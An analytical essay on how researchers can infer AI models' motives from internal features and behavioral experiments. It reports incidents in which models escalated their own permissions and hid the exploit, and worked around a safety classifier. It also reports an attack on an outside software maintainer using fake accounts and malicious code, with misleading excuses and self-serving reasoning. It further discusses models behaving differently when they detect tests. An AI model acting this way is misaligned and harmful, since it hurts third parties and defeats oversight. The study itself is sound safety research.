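In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model. An investigator with access to the model's internals again reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the awareness to a choice the model had made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

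The 7.6% figure for Mythos Preview counts single turns, while the newer 43% figure counts whole transcripts. The investigator and scoring rule also differ, so the two figures don't show that awareness has risen. Comparing the four newer models with each other is more informative because they share a scale.

cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The score might seem to provide this, since it requires a connection to a choice. But the connection is a judge's interpretation of the readings. To learn whether the choice would have been different without the awareness, researchers have to change what the model represents or what it has been told.

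*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that varied what models were told but did not examine their internals. The models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results cover a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

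A model may also react differently to being told it is being tested than to working that out itself. Anthropic could investigate this by taking readings from many runs without the extra line and checking whether Fable 5.2 cheated less often in the runs where it represented a test. Steering against that representation in the same runs would check whether it caused the difference.

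## From active concepts to motives

It is tempting to go straight from a list of active concepts to a motive. When Claude Mythos Preview gave itself forbidden permissions through an exploit that later deleted itself, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* takes this to suggest that the model knew it was breaking the rules, did so anyway and then lied about it. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

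1. A feature labelled "concealment" was active when the model made the exploit delete itself.
2. Therefore the model represented concealment.
3. Therefore the model made the exploit delete itself in order to conceal it.

Step 2 depends on the feature's label, which researchers can test on new text. Step 3 needs several further premises, because a concept can be active without a corresponding motive, just as a locksmith can think about burglary all day without planning to commit it.

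### A blocked permission setting

One session with Mythos Preview helps identify the missing premises, because the two instruments seemed to indicate different motives. After a classifier blocked a dangerous permission setting, the model wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting at launch. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active on the comment, while the verbalizer described a workaround that the model considered legitimate.

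The model may have represented a policy violation without applying the idea to its own comment. The classifier had just blocked the setting, so the feature could have reflected that earlier block. Researchers could test this by placing the same comment in a user-written script after the same block. If the feature is just as active there, it represents the text or the situation rather than the model's own conduct.

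The secrecy feature also doesn't show who was hiding what from whom. The comment disclosed the setting to the user, so if the model hid anything, it hid it from the classifier. A dictionary can list "secrecy" whether something is hidden from the user or from the classifier, just as it can list "actor, see, chef" without indicating who sees whom.

Even if the model represented its own comment as breaking a rule, it might not have cared about the rule. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras knows the limit but may care only about the fine. Anthropic considers the two readings of this session compatible for a similar reason. In the steering experiments, the same rule-breaking feature could encourage an action or lead to a refusal, which is another reason not to infer the model's attitude to a rule from its representation of that rule. A better test would keep the rule and remove its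 enforcement. If the model then wrote the setting straight into the script, that would show that the classifier, rather than the rule, had been restraining it.

The attitude may also belong to a character. Language models learn from novels, court reports and forum arguments, so they must represent guilt and deceit in people other than themselves. The same features may then be active when the model writes as an assistant in a scene that resembles such a story. It is hard to separate the assistant's attitudes from a character's, because the assistant is arguably a character too. A developer needs to know whether the attitude is stable. If the secrecy feature is no longer active when the task is reworded in a drier style, but the model still writes the comment, the feature was part of the scene and did not produce the behavior.

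Even a stable attitude may have had no effect on the comment, which researchers could test by removing the feature at its original strength.

Finally, a motive can be missing from the list because the dictionary has no feature for it. The most innocent explanation of the comment is that the model was leaving the decision to the user, who had the authority to make it. The dictionary may well have no single feature for that. Even if it does, a company looking for misconduct is unlikely to put that feature on a watch-list, though it will include features for evasion, secrecy and manipulation. Such a list can therefore provide evidence of a guilty motive but seldom of an innocent one.

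Continuing the session differently would help identify the model's motive more than a longer list of features would. If the user replied that they had decided against the setting, a model that was leaving the decision to the user should drop the matter, while one that was trying to get the setting in however it could might look for another way.

### How far one feature moves the odds

In an invented example, a coding agent breaks a customer's database, repairs it, and deletes the log before reporting that the job is done. A feature labelled "hiding evidence" is active as the agent writes the delete command. Its motive may be to keep the customer from learning about the breakage, to follow an instruction to leave no temporary files, or to prevent an automated check from failing on the error messages in the log.

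Deleting a log full of errors resembles hiding evidence whatever the reason for it, so all three motives make the feature likely. Let the probabilities be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the three motives were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior of one third by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to one:

| Motive | Before | Probability of the feature | After |
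|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the breakage from the customer | 33% | 0.9 | 38% |
| Follow the tidying instruction | 33% | 0.8 | 33% |
| Get past the automated check | 33% | 0.7 | 29% |

The feature fits the guilty motive best but has barely changed the odds. Equal priors also give that motive a generous starting probability. If long experience with this agent suggested priors of 1% for hiding the breakage, 60% for tidying and 39% for the check, the reading would raise the probability of hiding it to only 1.2%.

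Looking at more tokens can create false confidence. If the feature is active at ten tokens and we treat each as independent evidence, the probability of the guilty motive rises from one third to 72%. But neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. If the feature is active at the first token because of what deleting a log resembles, it will probably be active at the other nine for the same reason.

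Evidence separates the motives only if it is more likely under some of them than others. Suppose we run the task again and tell the agent at the start that the customer receives a live copy of the log. Deleting the log would no longer hide anything, so an agent that wanted to hide the breakage might delete it only 20% of the time, while an agent with either of the other two motives would still delete it 90% of the time. If the agent leaves the log alone, the probability that it had been hiding the breakage rises from 38% to 83%. If it deletes the log, that probability falls to 12%, and the next run should remove the automated check, because doing so would affect deletion under only one of the other two motives.

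These numbers are all made up, and a real investigator would have trouble estimating any of them. The calculation still helps in planning an investigation. Before taking a reading, an investigator can ask how probable it would be under each rival motive. If the probabilities are close, the reading will do little to distinguish the motives, however striking its label.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

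Steering is usually better evidence than activity alone, but even a large steering effect can fail to establish the motive. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own processing and then asked about its experience. They strengthened or suppressed features whose labels concerned deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in about 96% of trials when the features were suppressed and about 16% when they were strengthened.

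If suppressing deception features makes a model honest, the model seems to believe it is conscious and normally hide it. Berg and colleagues also report that suppressing the same features made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. They do not claim to have shown that the model is conscious.

The result remains controversial, and at least two other explanations fit it. Developers commonly train chat models to deny having experiences. If the steered features help produce that learned denial, suppressing them would remove it, regardless of what the model represents about itself. Alternatively, suppressing role-play may make the model write less like the assistant and more like ordinary human text, whose writers almost always write as conscious beings. TruthfulQA results can't distinguish between these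 explanations, because the benchmark covers questions with known answers, and a feature could affect accuracy on those questions but affect something else when the model is asked about its experiences.

A good control would be to ask the steered model questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it has a body or ate breakfast. If suppressing the features also makes the model claim that it ate breakfast, then suppression doesn't simply make it honest. If the model still denies eating breakfast while claiming to have experience, it is more plausible that suppression makes it honest, though its claim to have experience could be sincere and still mistaken.

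### What it takes to have a belief or a goal

Deciding whether a model has lied requires knowing what it believed, and philosophers have proposed tests for belief. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets three conditions for the simpler notion of representation. Part of an activation represents a property if it carries information about that property, the model uses that information in its task, and it can misrepresent the property. Under the third condition, putting a wrong value into the activation should make the model behave as if that value were true. The representation of Texas in the Dallas example meets all three conditions, as the swap for California showed. For the secrecy feature in the permissions session, activity on relevant text is evidence only about the first condition.

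Attributing a belief to a model requires more than finding an active concept. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did not generalize reliably even to simple negations of the kinds of statements they were trained on. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

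A model's belief that "this target is real" should usually be strong when the target is real and the model has good evidence of that. If the model gives this belief a probability of 0.9, it should give "this target is simulated" about 0.1. The same form of representation should work for websites, databases and people, and the model's actions should depend on it. A feature can have a sensible label and still fail all of these conditions except, perhaps, the first.

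Daniel Dennett's approach suits goals better because it does not require an inner item corresponding to each goal. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has the beliefs and goals we need to attribute to it, assuming it is rational, to predict its behavior well. On this view, a model wants to win if attributing that goal to it predicts what it does next, whether or not it has an active feature for winning.

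Dennett accepted that two attributions might predict equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. A developer has more reason to worry about such a tie, because two motives that fit every transcript so far may lead to different behavior in the next one, for instance when hiding a mistake and finishing the job require different actions. So the developer has to look for a situation where the motives differ in this way, as in the rerun with the live copy of the log.

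### The UK AISI incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a question of this kind while testing models on exercises that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

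In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

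The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning that they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it was trying to win a game and didn't think it was hurting anyone. If it didn't believe this, the explanation is much worse, because it was willing to attack people who it thought might be real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the belief by changing the evidence. They replayed the task in a simulator from just before the model submitted the malicious code, when it was working from a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 clues and statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

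After about four additions of information about the victim, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 replays that had all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 replays, so an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks at this stage.

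The model's answers about the maintainer failed Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, since its actions did not depend on them. This doesn't quite show that the model was attacking someone it believed to be real. A direct question may prompt it to weigh evidence that it doesn't weigh while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

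They also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorize attacking an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern motivated reasoning because the model reached whatever conclusion made it acceptable to carry on.

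The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the false conclusion were bound to look worse than arguments for the true one. A useful control would be a replay in which the target was simulated but the clues suggested a real person. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability cannot explain it.

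### What Anthropic found inside the model

Anthropic had already read Mythos 5's activations in a similar incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic had first reported that the model attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

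The internal evidence came from a verbalizer and from the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Together they weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Because researchers have more experience interpreting the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, Anthropic trusted those more than these readings.

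A clearer reading would not have settled the matter either. An activation that encodes "real internet" while the model writes "simulation" could be a belief that the text hides, a doubt, a possibility the model had considered and rejected, or a remnant of evidence it had just read. In June, Anthropic had reported interpretability evidence that Mythos 5 was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. That doesn't help much in determining whether the model thought the victim was real, because breaking into a computer is transgressive in some sense even in a game where the goal is to break into computers.

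The experiments on behavior were more informative. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. When stronger clues that the internet was real were inserted just before the model committed to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went on to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without these clues.

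A single line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading by its original route, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. In AISI's replays, 16 additions had not been enough. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic inserted its line before the model had committed to the plan, while AISI intervened when the attack was under way. XenoSpectrum likewise reports that in the October assessments, recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

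Anthropic also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Four explanations fit parts of this evidence. The model cannot have believed that a target was simulated while knowing that it was real, but biased reasoning and momentum are compatible with either state and with each other:

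| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistakenly believed the target was simulated | It repeatedly wrote so, and one unambiguous line stopped the PyPI upload | Information about the maintainer stopped none of AISI's replays |
| It reasoned towards whatever let it finish the task | It read the same evidence differently outside the task | Biased reasoning did not increase over the training runs Anthropic examined |
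| It kept going because it had already started | Reminders lost much of their effect within three turns | This does not explain why it chose an outside target |
| It knew the target was real and hid this | It admitted possible harm in 27% of notes described as private, against 13% otherwise | Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone |

AISI and Anthropic largely agree on the second explanation, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, but differ on its origin. AISI suspects that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches convenient conclusions, though it acknowledges that its evidence is indirect. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not increase over training, which suggests to Anthropic that its training environments do not directly reward it, though they could have preserved an existing habit.

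Anthropic and AISI differ over why newer models attack less often. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed, and reports that adding more of it reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so far more often.

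Internal readings could help answer this question. Researchers could suppress Mythos 5.1's representation of being tested, check that it no longer affected the model's answers about its situation, and run the scenarios again. If attacks stayed rare, the case for better training would be stronger. If attacks returned, but did not return when researchers suppressed comparable directions instead, AISI's worry would look justified.

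### A defence of modest claims

It may still be possible to attribute motives to a model. People attribute motives to each other without examining any neurons, and courts infer a person's intent from what that person knew, planned and did afterwards. Human accounts of motive are often unreliable too. Requiring a feature reading to prove a motive before we attribute it to a model would set a stricter standard than we have ever applied to people.

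Several moderately good pieces of evidence can also make a conclusion much more likely when combined, provided they are not all wrong for the same reason. In the log example, the chance that the agent had been hiding the breakage was 83% after the rerun with a live copy. Suppose that removing the "hiding evidence" feature from the original run also makes deletion much rarer, while removing comparable features does not. If this result has a probability of 0.7 when the agent was hiding the breakage and 0.2 under each of the other motives, the chance rises to about 94%. The feature's activity changed the odds very little, but it was useful for choosing which intervention to try.

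The 94% figure is valid only if the true motive is one of the three. If the agent deleted the log for a reason nobody thought of, the calculation will give a high probability to a wrong motive. An investigator should therefore keep some probability for "something else" and try to predict new cases before relying on the answer. The argument also depends on the developer having left the reading out of training, since training a model against a reading can make that reading less trustworthy.

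A claim about motive is modest if it is about what would have changed the behavior. The experiments support the claim that Mythos 5's attacks depended less on its stated view of the victim than on how far the attack had gone and whether a recent instruction ruled it out. The evidence comes from two organizations and two incidents, and it doesn't rely on the model's own account of what it believed.

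"Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was real" is a much stronger claim. To support it, researchers would need to find a representation of people as real or simulated that remains coherent under negation, works for people other than this maintainer, and changes the model's actions when altered. They would also have to show that this representation had the value "real" when the model wrote "persona".
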